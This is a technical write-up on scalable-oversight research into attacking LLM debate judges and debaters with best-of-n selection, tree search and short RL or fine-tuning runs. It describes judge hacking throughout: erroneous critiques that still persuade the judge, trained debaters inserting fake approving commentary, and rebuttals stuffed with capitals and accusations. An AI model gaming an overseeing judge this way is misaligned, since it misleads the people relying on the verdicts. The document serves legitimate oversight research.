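Early debate experiments used rougher methods to avoid the problem. According to Arcadia Alignment, Khan and colleagues (2024) filled in the opponent's turn with a placeholder and selected the argument that the judge scored highest. Because this selection doesn't involve a real reply, it may favour an argument that scores well on its own over one that would survive a rebuttal.

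Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), had Gemini 1.5 Pro write four arguments and select the most persuasive. The judge's accuracy hardly changed compared with using a single argument. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, since best-of-n is meant as a proxy for training. However, accuracy is a poor measure of an attacker's strength here because both debaters had the same selection step, so even large gains in persuasiveness could have cancelled out. A model's guess about what is persuasive is also a weaker guide than the judge's own score.

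### Optimising both debaters by selection

Arcadia Alignment's experiments used the judge to score each candidate and accounted for the opponent's replies. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took over 52,000 calls and cost about $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and treated the result as the proposer's chance of winning. This gives a continuous score without the noise of counting votes.

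The calculation works backwards from the last move. In a debate without rebuttals, the calculation first applies best-of-m to the critiques of each solution, favouring those that lower the proposer's score. The average score under that selection is the solution's value, and best-of-n then selects among solutions by value. In a debate with rebuttals, selection among the replies to each critique comes first. Because n and m are separate, the researchers could strengthen one player without changing the other.

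A made-up example shows how a stronger critic could change which solution the proposer prefers. Solution A contains a flaw, and its three critiques leave the proposer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Solution B is sound, and its critiques leave scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.57. A best-of-2 critic picks the most damaging critique with probability 5/9, the next with 3/9 and the weakest with 1/9. A's average falls to 0.42 and B's only to 0.54, so the proposer now prefers B. If the stronger critic had lowered both averages equally, the proposer would still have preferred A.

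The researchers used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F-Lean, a collection of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. They chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually didn't. Selecting among solutions generally raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. Without a critic, judge hacking was visible on the programming questions by n = 10.

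Adding an ordinary prompted critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming questions and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and on the puzzles but hurt on Lean. To check whether the extra text alone explained these gains, the researchers gave a lone proposer a matching budget of thinking tokens. Debate still did better than the lone proposer on programming and the puzzles, but worse on Lean.

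Optimising the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. The result was similar for several debater models, three judges and 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved at least once but not every time in 50 attempts. It also held on the programming questions when the judge reasoned before answering and the researchers averaged eight verdicts. But the confidence intervals do not rule out a small benefit or harm. Stronger selection puts more weight on fewer critiques, so the estimates are noisier where an effect should be largest.

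Results also varied between questions, which the average does not show. On five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critic helped, because a numerical counterexample convinced the judge most easily and only some critiques contained one. On another question, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

This selection can reward a critique that persuades the judge despite containing an error. In one example, a program used a wrong formula for the expected length of a random walk on a tree. A weak critique tried several small cases, found no error and left the proposer with a score of 0.59. The winning critique reduced the score to zero by pointing out that the formula gives 6 for a centre with two leaves and claiming that the answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first leaf and four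 more on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the program fails on this case, and its own wrong answer didn't stop it from fully persuading the judge.

A follow-up comment under the post separates two uses of extra critiques. Averaging them gives a more accurate estimate of how a solution fares against an ordinary critic, while picking the harshest gives a stronger critic. The comment reports that averaging accounted for most of the benefit, and that picking the harshest added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. This fits the selection problem described above, since a proposer chosen on a single critique may just have been lucky.

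Optimising the proposer while the critic stays ordinary is, in exploitability terms, a direct attack on a frozen critic. The win rates need one correction before they can serve as strict bounds, because the procedure uses the same critiques to select a solution and to score it. The bias from this reuse should be small with 50 equally weighted critiques, but it grows with a best-of-10 critic, where five critiques carry about two thirds of the weight. Accuracy doesn't have this bias because it is measured against the known answers.

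Arcadia Alignment lists several limits of its study. The researchers used few questions and didn't test how sensitive the results are to the debaters' prompts. To save money, they had the debaters write without private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, by which time the judge was less likely to accept it. The main experiments used only judges that answer in one word, because the method needs a smooth score. If a reasoning judge gave five verdicts on each solution, many solutions would tie at five out of five and selection could not separate them. Because the procedure treats each question separately, it can't show whether a debater would learn a trick that works across questions.

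### What selection predicts about reinforcement learning

Best-of-n draws about as many samples per question as a single step of RL, and nobody trains for only one step, so one could object that it is a poor proxy for training. Arcadia Alignment replies that a single step barely changes a model's weights, while selection applies the whole preference to the outputs at once. The rise of over 20 points in win rate and the judge hacking at n = 10 suggest that the selection pressure is considerable, but they don't show whether it pushes in the same direction as a long training run.

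Gao and colleagues compared the two optimisers directly, but not in a debate. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, and these gave the "proxy" score that the optimisers maximised. In a debate, the proxy score corresponds to the judge's verdict and the gold score to the quality of the answer.

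With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
d(α − β ln d) for RL.

Here α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of α and β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score would peak at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), or n of about 150. By n = 60,000 it would have fallen by a third from its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

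RL reached the same improvement and the same overoptimisation as best-of-n only at a far higher KL divergence. Some of the change that RL makes to a model is unrelated to the reward but still adds to the KL divergence. A best-of-n curve of win rate against KL divergence therefore can't be extended to predict the result of an RL run.

Best-of-n and RL looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. RL started with a somewhat larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher gold peak, but the curves had similar shapes. For debates, this suggests comparing accuracy at equal win rates. If accuracy falls as best-of-n raises a proposer's win rate from 50% to 62%, an RL run may well show a similar fall over that range and then reach higher win rates than best-of-n did. Arcadia Alignment makes the same argument and expects the slope of its curves,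 but not their height, to carry over to training. It says the correspondence is less clear with two players.

A theoretical result helps explain why the height differs. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from its starting model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same limit applies to judge scores if they are roughly normal over the model's outputs. For best-of-n sampling with n = 10, the limit is 1.67σ and the average gain for normal scores is 1.54σ. With n = 1,000, these rise to 3.44σ and 3.24σ.

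Best-of-n gains nearly as much as any attacker could at the same distance from the starting model. It falls short of a best response because it stays near that model. Moving further takes many more samples, since a hundred times as many only doubles the gain. RL can move much further. The normal approximation breaks down for win rates near 100%, where there is little left to gain.

Aouad and colleagues also find that the achievable true reward grows with the square root of either K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. This law closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It implies that raising the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would increase the achievable gain by only about a tenth, so collecting more comparisons may be a slow way to protect a trained verifier. The experiments cover best-of-n and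 direct reweighting of the starting model's outputs.

No published experiment has attacked the same debate judge with both best-of-n and a full RL run, but results from separate projects can be compared. Best-of-n selection without a critic led to judge hacking on programming questions, as RL did on mathematics for Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). The two methods seem to give different results with frozen critics. A fixed prompted critic was about as good as an optimised one in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that RL against frozen critics worked no better than RL without a critic.

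The models, tasks and judges differ, so there may be several reasons. One explanation that fits both results is that ten draws are too few to reveal a fixed critic's weaknesses, but a long training run finds them. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimised critic may matter only once the proposer is exploiting the prompted one. If so, best-of-10 would make frozen critics look safer than they are.

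### Whether training reaches beyond sampling

How far best-of-n can fall short of RL depends partly on whether RL discovers strategies that the starting model would almost never produce. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether it does, using problems whose answers a program can check.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better than their starting models at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes good answers more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning.

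If Yue and colleagues are right, best-of-n with a large enough n would find nearly everything that RL finds. This applies better to attacks on a judge than to ordinary problem solving, because an attacker who wants the judge's approval can test each attempt on the judge. Someone who wants correct answers needs a way to recognise the right attempt, and may pick a wrong one. Yue and colleagues also had to check by hand that correct answers didn't come from lucky guesses. An attacker doesn't need this check, because a text that persuades the judge for a bad reason is just as useful.

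As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would eventually produce any solution, so a claim about what a model can sample is meaningful only at a realistic k. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present a case where a realistic k was not enough. They invented a programming language for sorting robots by coloured tape, so that no model could have seen it in training. On one family of problems, Qwen3-4B never succeeded in 128 attempts, and RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because no attempt passed.

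Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. The model solved under 1% of problems for about 450 more steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Before training, it had failed all 128 attempts on each of the family's 100 test problems, which implies an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Tens of thousands of attempts might still have produced a success, but 10 or 100 would rarely be enough.

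Easier problems can have the same effect as partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), adding easier examples to the training mixture let a model learn a harder task it could not originally solve. Wang and colleagues likewise first trained their Go attacker against weaker versions of KataGo.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Some of the models came from ProRL, a long training recipe whose developers claim it extends what models can solve. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts could easily have no successes in the next set. But chance alone would not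 produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. A best-of-n attacker sampling from the starting model could therefore match the trained model on this task if it drew enough samples. On three other tasks, including another version of graph colouring, the trained model still solved more questions than the starting model at the largest number of attempts.

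These results suggest that RL mostly makes existing successes more frequent but sometimes produces new ones, especially when partial success earns reward. Debate rewards often give partial credit because they average several votes. Suppose a winning attack combines three habits that each appear independently in 1% of outputs. All three appear together in one in a million outputs, so best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding the combination. If each habit wins a few votes by itself, RL can make them common one after another. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which RL taught models to combine skills they had first learned separately.

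None of these experiments rewarded a model for persuading a judge, so the size of the effect for attackers is unknown.

### Selecting for each question separately

Best-of-n can also beat a trained attacker because it uses the judge to score candidates on every question, while a trained attacker writes without seeing the score and relies on patterns it learned from other questions.

A hypothetical judge accepts a wrong solution if it contains the right one of ten stock phrases, and the right phrase varies unpredictably between questions. The starting model uses each phrase equally often and wins 10% of the time. Training can't improve on this for new questions because the attacker can't predict which phrase will work. Best-of-10 wins 65% of the time, which is the chance that ten draws include the right phrase, and best-of-50 wins more than 99%.

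If one phrase fools the judge on every question but the model uses it in only one of 10,000 solutions, the model may produce it a few times during RL training and then learn to use it everywhere. Best-of-10 draws new solutions for each question, so the phrase would turn up on only about one question in a thousand. In the experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, RL made fake commentary approving a solution nearly universal. Best-of-10 would miss this trick on almost every question if it were that rare at the start.

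A best-of-n score may be higher than anything a training run would reach, even when fresh verdicts confirm it. Reading the selected texts can help show whether it is. If the same tactic keeps winning on unrelated questions, a model would probably learn it in training, and an experimenter can prompt for it and measure how often it wins. A debate training run may never exploit the weakness if each text wins through a quirk of its own question.

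## Searching ahead over several debate turns

In a debate where the attacker writes more than once, its best first turn may bring no advantage until a later turn. The attacker can search for such turns by running copies of the target and the judge, before committing to a text, to see how the debate would continue and end. It then plays its chosen turn, waits for the target's real reply and searches again.

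### Why the best-looking turn can lose

In a made-up four-turn debate, a critic tries to beat a frozen proposer. The proposer has already written its solution, which leaves the critic's critique, the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's final reply. If the critic attacks at once, the proposer's chance of winning is 45%, and it stays there because the rebuttal answers the attack and the critic's final reply adds nothing. If the critic first agrees with the solution, the proposer's chance rises to 80%, but the rebuttal then has no attack to answer, and an attack in the final reply cuts the chance to 25%.

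Greedy selection draws several candidate turns given the transcript so far. The judge scores each one as if the debate ended there, and the attacker plays the candidate with the best score. In the example, greedy selection compares 45% with 80% and attacks at once, so the critic wins 55% of debates. Agreeing first would have won 75%. Drawing a thousand candidates wouldn't help, because every agreement scores badly when the judge compares candidates. Agreeing first resembles the agree-then-attack strategy that critics learned through RL in the Qwen project.

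Playing each candidate to the end may not be enough either. Suppose that after agreeing, the critic's unmodified model goes on agreeing 90% of the time and attacks only 10% of the time. Agreement then leaves the proposer with an average chance of

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.745,

and the attacker still rejects it. To find the better line, the attacker must also choose its last turn well inside the simulation.

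Greedy selection loses less relative to searching ahead when the opponent can't reply. In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, two debaters simultaneously wrote one argument each, without seeing the other's. The researchers sampled several arguments and kept the one that made the judge most confident, using a one-sentence dummy in place of the opponent's argument. Debaters' ratings rose as they sampled more arguments. There were no later turns to plan for, so the selection step left out only the opponent's actual argument.

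### Expanding every branch

Full expansion takes the transcript, the number of texts to sample at each turn and the number of turns left. It samples that many continuations at every turn until the debate ends, has the judge score each finished debate and works backwards from the scores. At the attacker's turns it keeps the option with the highest value, and at the target's turns it averages over the sampled replies. It returns the next turn with the highest value.

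The averaging matters because a frozen target doesn't adapt. In the example, suppose the proposer responds to agreement in one of two ways. Three times in four it restates its answer, and the final attack leaves it a 15% chance. Otherwise it uses the rebuttal to defend its weakest step in advance, which leaves it 55%. The average is

0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.25.

A minimax search assumes the opponent always picks its best reply. It would value agreement at 55% for the proposer and attack at once, as greedy selection does. That caution makes sense against an opponent that can learn, but against this target it leaves the attacker 20 points worse off.

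Full expansion quickly becomes expensive. With ten options at each of four turns, the models write 11,110 texts and the judge reads 10,000 finished transcripts, casting 80,000 votes if it votes eight times on each. A critic that starts from a written solution has only three turns to expand, which makes 1,000 transcripts. Arcadia Alignment's three-turn trees cost about $500 per question to write, plus $3 to judge. A fourth turn with ten replies to each of the 50,000 rebuttals would add 500,000 calls, or nearly $5,000 per question at the same price per call.

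Little of this work carries over to the next turn, because the opponent's real reply almost never matches a simulated one word for word. The attacker has to expand the tree again from the new transcript, whereas in Go the opponent's real move is already a branch in the tree.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores promising branches more than others. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for conversations that adapts easily to debate. Its inputs are the transcript, a set of candidate turns, a maximum number of simulations and a maximum depth.

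Each simulation starts from the current transcript and moves down the tree. At each of the attacker's turns, it follows the candidate with the highest value of

Q + λ√(ln N / n),

where Q is the candidate's average score so far, n is how many simulations have tried it, N is how many have reached this point in the debate, and λ controls how much the search explores. On reaching an untried candidate, the simulation adds it to the tree, draws a reply from the target and plays the debate to its end or to the maximum depth. The result then updates the average of every turn along the path. When the budget runs out, the attacker plays the first turn with the highest average.

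In the made-up debate, suppose 15 simulations have run and λ is 0.4. In twelve, the critic attacked immediately and scored 0.55 on average. In the other three, it agreed first. It then kept agreeing in two of them, scoring 0.20 each time, and ended with an attack in the third, scoring 0.85, for an average of 0.42. The formula gives 0.55 + 0.19 = 0.74 for attacking and 0.42 + 0.38 = 0.80 for agreeing, so the next simulation tries agreement again despite its lower average. As the search chooses a final attack more often, the average for agreement rises towards 0.75.

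The search has to keep a small set of the target's sampled replies at each point and return to them. The target replies in free text, so if every simulation drew a new reply, the search would never reach the same later turn twice and couldn't find which final turn works.

Arcadia Alignment considered MCTS but didn't use it. MCTS explores different branches for each combination of player strengths, so the study couldn't have used a single tree for all its comparisons. An attacker facing one frozen target doesn't have this problem, but it does need enough simulations. When Timbers and colleagues tuned their approximate best response on games with hidden information, the number of simulations had a very large effect on the results, while the network design made little difference.

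Search can only choose among the turns that the attacker's model generates. Ten samples from one prompt may all be versions of the same attack, and then the search tree never includes a turn that agrees with the opponent. One remedy is to request a candidate of each type, but the search is then limited to the types on the list, much as search in poker is limited by a short list of bet sizes.

### Hidden cards and hidden reasoning

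In poker, the attacker can list all 1,326 hands the opponent could hold and update the probability of each one exactly. Timbers and colleagues restrict their method to games where such a list fits in memory.

A debater's private reasoning is also hidden information, but nobody can list the possibilities. If the target discards its reasoning after each turn, the hidden reasoning doesn't matter, because the next reply depends only on the visible transcript. The attacker can then simulate that reply correctly by running a copy of the target on the transcript. Arcadia Alignment's debaters wrote without private reasoning, so the problem didn't arise.

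Searching ahead is difficult when the target can still read earlier reasoning that the attacker can't see. For example, a proposer's reasoning may identify a gap in its proof that the solution doesn't mention, and include a defence in case the critic finds it. The attacker can have a copy of the target generate new reasoning from the visible transcript, but that reasoning may not include the defence, in which case the search would overrate an attack on the gap.

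The attacker could in principle still use Bayes' rule, by sampling many chains of reasoning and weighting each by how likely the target would be to write the visible text after it. In practice, the weights are so uneven that one sample would usually take nearly all the weight, leaving the attacker with little more than a single guess. For example, if one chain makes each token of a 200-token text 5% less likely than another chain does, its weight is 0.95^200 of the other's, or about 1/28,500.

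An unfinished poker hand is also easy to value by assuming that both players check or call to the end. The closest equivalent in debate is to ask for a verdict on the unfinished transcript, which is what misled the greedy critic. The alternatives are to play every simulation to the end, which takes more model calls, or to train a model to predict the final verdict from a partial debate.

### What the attacker may simulate

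As with best-of-n sampling, an attacker may run copies of the target inside its search, but it must not use the random choices the target will make in the real debate or the private reasoning behind the turns already played. Timbers and colleagues follow the same rule. Their search samples the opponent's hidden cards from the correct probabilities and never looks at the real ones, which a best response isn't allowed to know.

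Lisý and Bowling give a rule for poker programs whose strategy the attacker can only sample. The attacker estimates the program's action probabilities from repeated samples, and the program then draws its real action independently. In a debate, the experimenter must likewise draw the target's real reply independently of the simulated ones. A fixed random seed can break this rule by accident, because a copy that shares the real target's seed produces the same reply. The attacker then chooses its turn already knowing a reply that should have been random.

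Within these limits, a bad simulation weakens the attacker but doesn't invalidate its score. Lisý and Bowling note that their lower bound holds under any change to the lookahead or to the estimate of how the hand will end, because the attacker still plays legal poker. In their chess and Go experiments, Timbers and colleagues simulated a weaker opponent than the real one. Their search drew AlphaZero's moves from its neural network alone, while the real AlphaZero also searched before moving.

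The search's own prediction, however, is not a valid bound. Suppose the critic in the made-up debate simulates only one reply to its agreement. Three times in four it sees the proposer restate its answer, predicts a win rate of 85% and agrees. Otherwise it sees the advance defence and attacks at once, with a predicted win rate of 55%. The predictions average

0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 77.5%,

although the best response wins only 75%. In real debates, the critic wins

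0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 70%.

The attacker loses five points by using the single sample, and 70% is a sound lower bound. A learned value model creates the same risk, because a search that maximises its predictions will favour positions that the model overrates. Only complete debates against the real target, with fresh verdicts, give a valid score.

### Tree search in persuasion and dialogue

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of multi-turn tree search against a frozen, debate-trained LLM debater. No one appears to have compared such a search with best-of-n at an equal number of model calls either, in debate or in persuasion. The closest work is Arcadia Alignment's, which uses trees with an ordinary prompted critic.

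*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system for competitive debates on motions that have no correct answer. Before a debate, it writes a tree of claims, counterarguments and answers to those counterarguments. Scoring models rate how well each argument supports its own side or damages the argument it replies to. TreeDebater then computes an argument's strength as its rating minus a fraction γ of the strength of its best counterargument.

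Suppose γ = 0.5 and one claim is rated 0.8, while its best counterargument is rated 0.7 and has no answer. The claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. A second claim is rated 0.7, and its best counterargument is also rated 0.7, but an answer rated 0.8 reduces that counterargument's strength to 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. The second claim's strength is therefore 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so TreeDebater would prefer it.

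Human listeners compared TreeDebater with an earlier multi-agent system, Agent4Debate. When both systems wrote the same stage of a debate using Gemini 2.0 Flash, listeners preferred TreeDebater's version in 45% of comparisons and Agent4Debate's in 28%. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 50% and 20%. In full debates using Gemini, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%. The full debates covered only four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek.

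It is unclear how much of this gain came from looking ahead, because TreeDebater also tracks the debate in a second tree, revises its speeches with feedback from a simulated audience and controls their length. When Wang and colleagues removed the trees, they reported the effect on the types of argument it used, not on its win rate. Its scoring is a form of minimax, which suits an unknown opponent better than a frozen one. It chooses among proposing, reinforcing, attacking and rebutting, so feigning agreement is not one of its options.

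Chen and colleagues compared search with greedy selection, but in ordinary conversations rather than debates. Their system chose a chatbot's replies over five turns to make a simulated user write more, or to keep the conversation harmless. With a few seconds of planning per turn, MCTS that used a language model to simulate the user tended to do worse than greedy selection. Each simulated conversation took so long that the search could run only a few.

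The paper's own method, SCOPE, replaces those simulations with small models that predict how a numerical representation of the conversation's meaning will change as it continues. One second of planning with SCOPE earned more reward than 70 seconds of ordinary MCTS. Searching deeper generally helped, but the benefit levelled off at about four turns.

The comparison gave each method the same amount of time rather than the same number of calls, which suits a chatbot that must answer quickly. An attacker has no such deadline. At 70 seconds per turn, 1,000 debates with two attacker turns each would take about 39 hours if run one after another, and less in parallel. SCOPE's shortcut could also speed up an attack on a debater, but its small models would have to predict what sways the judge, whose decision may depend on a single number or word in a proof.

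How much a search can gain also depends on whether later turns affect the verdict. Rebuttals hardly mattered in the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in adding a rebuttal to debate training in preliminary runs with their standard judge. With their weakened judge, however, adding one raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level of two-turn debates with the standard judge, though the proposer also learned to fill its rebuttals with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Lookahead is therefore likely to gain more against a weak judge than against a strong one.

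## Short fine-tuning runs

Best-of-n sampling and search need copies of the target and the judge in every debate, because nothing the attacker discovers in one debate carries over to the next. Fine-tuning stores what worked in the attacker's weights, so the attacker can later write each text once without querying the judge. Short runs take less compute than a full RL run because they reuse existing debates, train fewer weights or stop early.

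### Learning from won and lost debates

Supervised training on winning transcripts is the option that takes the least compute. An experimenter samples texts, keeps those that scored highest and trains the attacker to make them more likely. Winners from an earlier best-of-n experiment can be used instead of new samples.

A model that imitated these texts perfectly would match best-of-n in a single draw, so it would have the same limit. With n = 10, a strategy that the model used once in 10,000 texts before fine-tuning would appear at most once in 1,000 afterward.

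Expert iteration repeats this cycle with the updated model, which multiplies the gains. Four rounds of tenfold selection could in principle take a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 texts and make it the usual one. But selection can only reinforce a strategy that appears in the batch, and a first batch of 640 texts has a 6% chance of including this one.

Preference training uses pairs of texts written for the same prompt, one that won and one that lost. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Supervised training on winners reinforces everything in them, including phrases that are just as common in losing texts. In preference training, those phrases roughly cancel out. The pairs still come from the attacker's own samples, so preference training can't reinforce a strategy the attacker never wrote.

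The main example in debate is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael. They trained Llama 3 8B to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then ran several rounds of DPO. Each preference pair consisted of two speeches for the same side of a question. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts because the original version sided with a lone debater 72% of the time.

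Ordinary DPO records only which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the margin, by training the model towards a preference for the first speech of

σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after each speech, γ is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With γ = 5, for example, confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.73, and 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.92. A narrow win, which may be due to noise, therefore changes the model less than a clear one.

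Two debaters trained this way, one rewarded for the logarithm of the judge's confidence and the other for its log-odds, beat the supervised model in 79% and 76% of contests, respectively. A third, rewarded for the confidence itself, beat each of those two in nearly 60% of contests. Each contest covered the same question twice with the sides swapped, so neither player had an advantage and the value of the game was 50%. The supervised debater was therefore exploitable by at least 29 percentage points, apart from sampling error, although Arnesen and colleagues had not set out to attack it.

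Training also made the judge's verdicts four percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the same model. Training a lone debater to persuade the judge did not improve their accuracy.

### Training fewer weights

These methods and RL can all train a small adapter instead of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction sBA to it, where s is a constant and B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how much the adapter can store.

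An adapter reduces the resources needed for training but doesn't change what the attacker learns from, so an adapter trained on best-of-n winners still has the limits of best-of-n. Adapters are convenient when the attacker starts as a copy of the target, because one server can hold the shared weights and apply the adapter only on the attacker's turns.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. It attributes this to how little RL needs to store, since each attempt supplies only about one bit of information. Training with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters.

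The same calculation applies to a debate. Eight votes can give nine different results, so each debate supplies at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. A run of 200 steps with 512 debates per step supplies at most about 325,000 bits. A small adapter should therefore have ample capacity for anything it could learn from a short run.

Other sources broadly agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, calls adapters surprisingly competitive in RL. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a set of competition problems, although that paper's training method gives feedback on every token and so supplies more information than RL. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

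Adapters do worse than full fine-tuning in supervised training on very large datasets, and sometimes with large batches. Thinking Machines Lab also found that they underperform when applied only to attention layers, and that they need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. A careless setup could therefore produce a weak attacker and make the target look safe.

Adapters and full fine-tuning can also reach equal scores while learning different things. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they change the structure of the weights in very different ways. None of these comparisons involved rewarding a model for persuading a judge, so it is unknown whether an adapter would find the same weaknesses in a debater as full fine-tuning.

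### What fifty steps of RL changed

The option that takes the most compute is to start a full RL run and stop it after a few dozen or a few hundred steps. RL keeps sampling from the updated model instead of training on a fixed set of transcripts, so the model can build on what it has already learned.

An early example in Anthropic's 2023 update is a 50-step run that began with a fine-tuned Claude 2. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its assigned answer minus the score for the other answer. Later checkpoints won more often than earlier ones. Best-of-n selection raised the trained debaters' ratings further, and the strongest debater had trained for all 50 steps and used the best of 16 arguments.

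Best-of-n selection still helped after 50 steps of training, so the training had not produced a best response. But more training might not have closed the gap, because best-of-n selection queries the judge on every question, which a trained debater can't do.

In a second experiment, the judge learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, while a judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. Because the judge was also training, the result can't show how well a frozen judge would have resisted the debaters.

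Both early projects assigned each debater a side. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues and in the Qwen project, the proposer chose its own answer, so researchers could see whether training it to win verdicts also improved its answers. Anthropic's 50 training steps would have been too few to reveal the Qwen judge's later decline.

### Why stopping early misses rare strategies

Suppose an attacker has two strategies. The common one wins 50% of verdicts and the rare one wins 90%, so the reward gap D is 0.4. The attacker initially uses the rare strategy with probability p.

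In an idealised form of policy-gradient training (the natural policy gradient, without sampling error), the logarithm of each strategy's probability changes by h times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is the same for both strategies, so the log-odds of the rare strategy, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by hD per step. At even odds this quantity is zero, so getting there takes

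ln((1 − p)/p) / (hD) steps.

With h = 0.5, this is 46 steps when p is 10⁻⁴ and 92 steps when p is 10⁻⁸, so a strategy that is ten thousand times rarer takes only twice as many steps.

Less favourable training rules take much longer. Plain gradient ascent on a separate score for each strategy raises the log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so the time to reach even odds grows roughly as 1/p.

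The delay can be longer still, because the model learns only from texts it writes. If each rollout uses the rare strategy with probability p, then with 512 rollouts per step the strategy first appears after an average of 1/(512p) steps. This is about 20 steps when p is 0.0001 and about 195,000 when p is 0.00000001. At the lower probability, a 200-step run has about a 0.1% chance of sampling the strategy even once.

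The reward curve can stay flat even after the strategy has started to spread. In the idealised example, the rare strategy goes from 0.01% to 1% of texts in the first 23 steps, but the attacker's average win rate rises only from 50% to 50.4%. With one verdict on each of 512 debates, the standard error is about two percentage points, so an experimenter who stopped after step 23 would miss the change and report that the attacker had learned nothing. Over the next 23 steps, the strategy reaches 50% of texts and the win rate rises to 70%.

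The robot-programming model of Sun and colleagues and the policies of Liu and colleagues had similar curves, with little progress for hundreds of steps and then a rapid rise. The two-strategy model could explain these jumps, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems changed the strategies of Qwen3-14B. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 solutions from before training with 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A rare strategy could take longer to appear after this kind of narrowing, because a model that settles on one winning approach samples the others less.

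Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the starting model's 16 solutions. On one programming question, all 16 of the starting model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search. But 16 samples are too few to show that the starting model could not produce a strategy, because one it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

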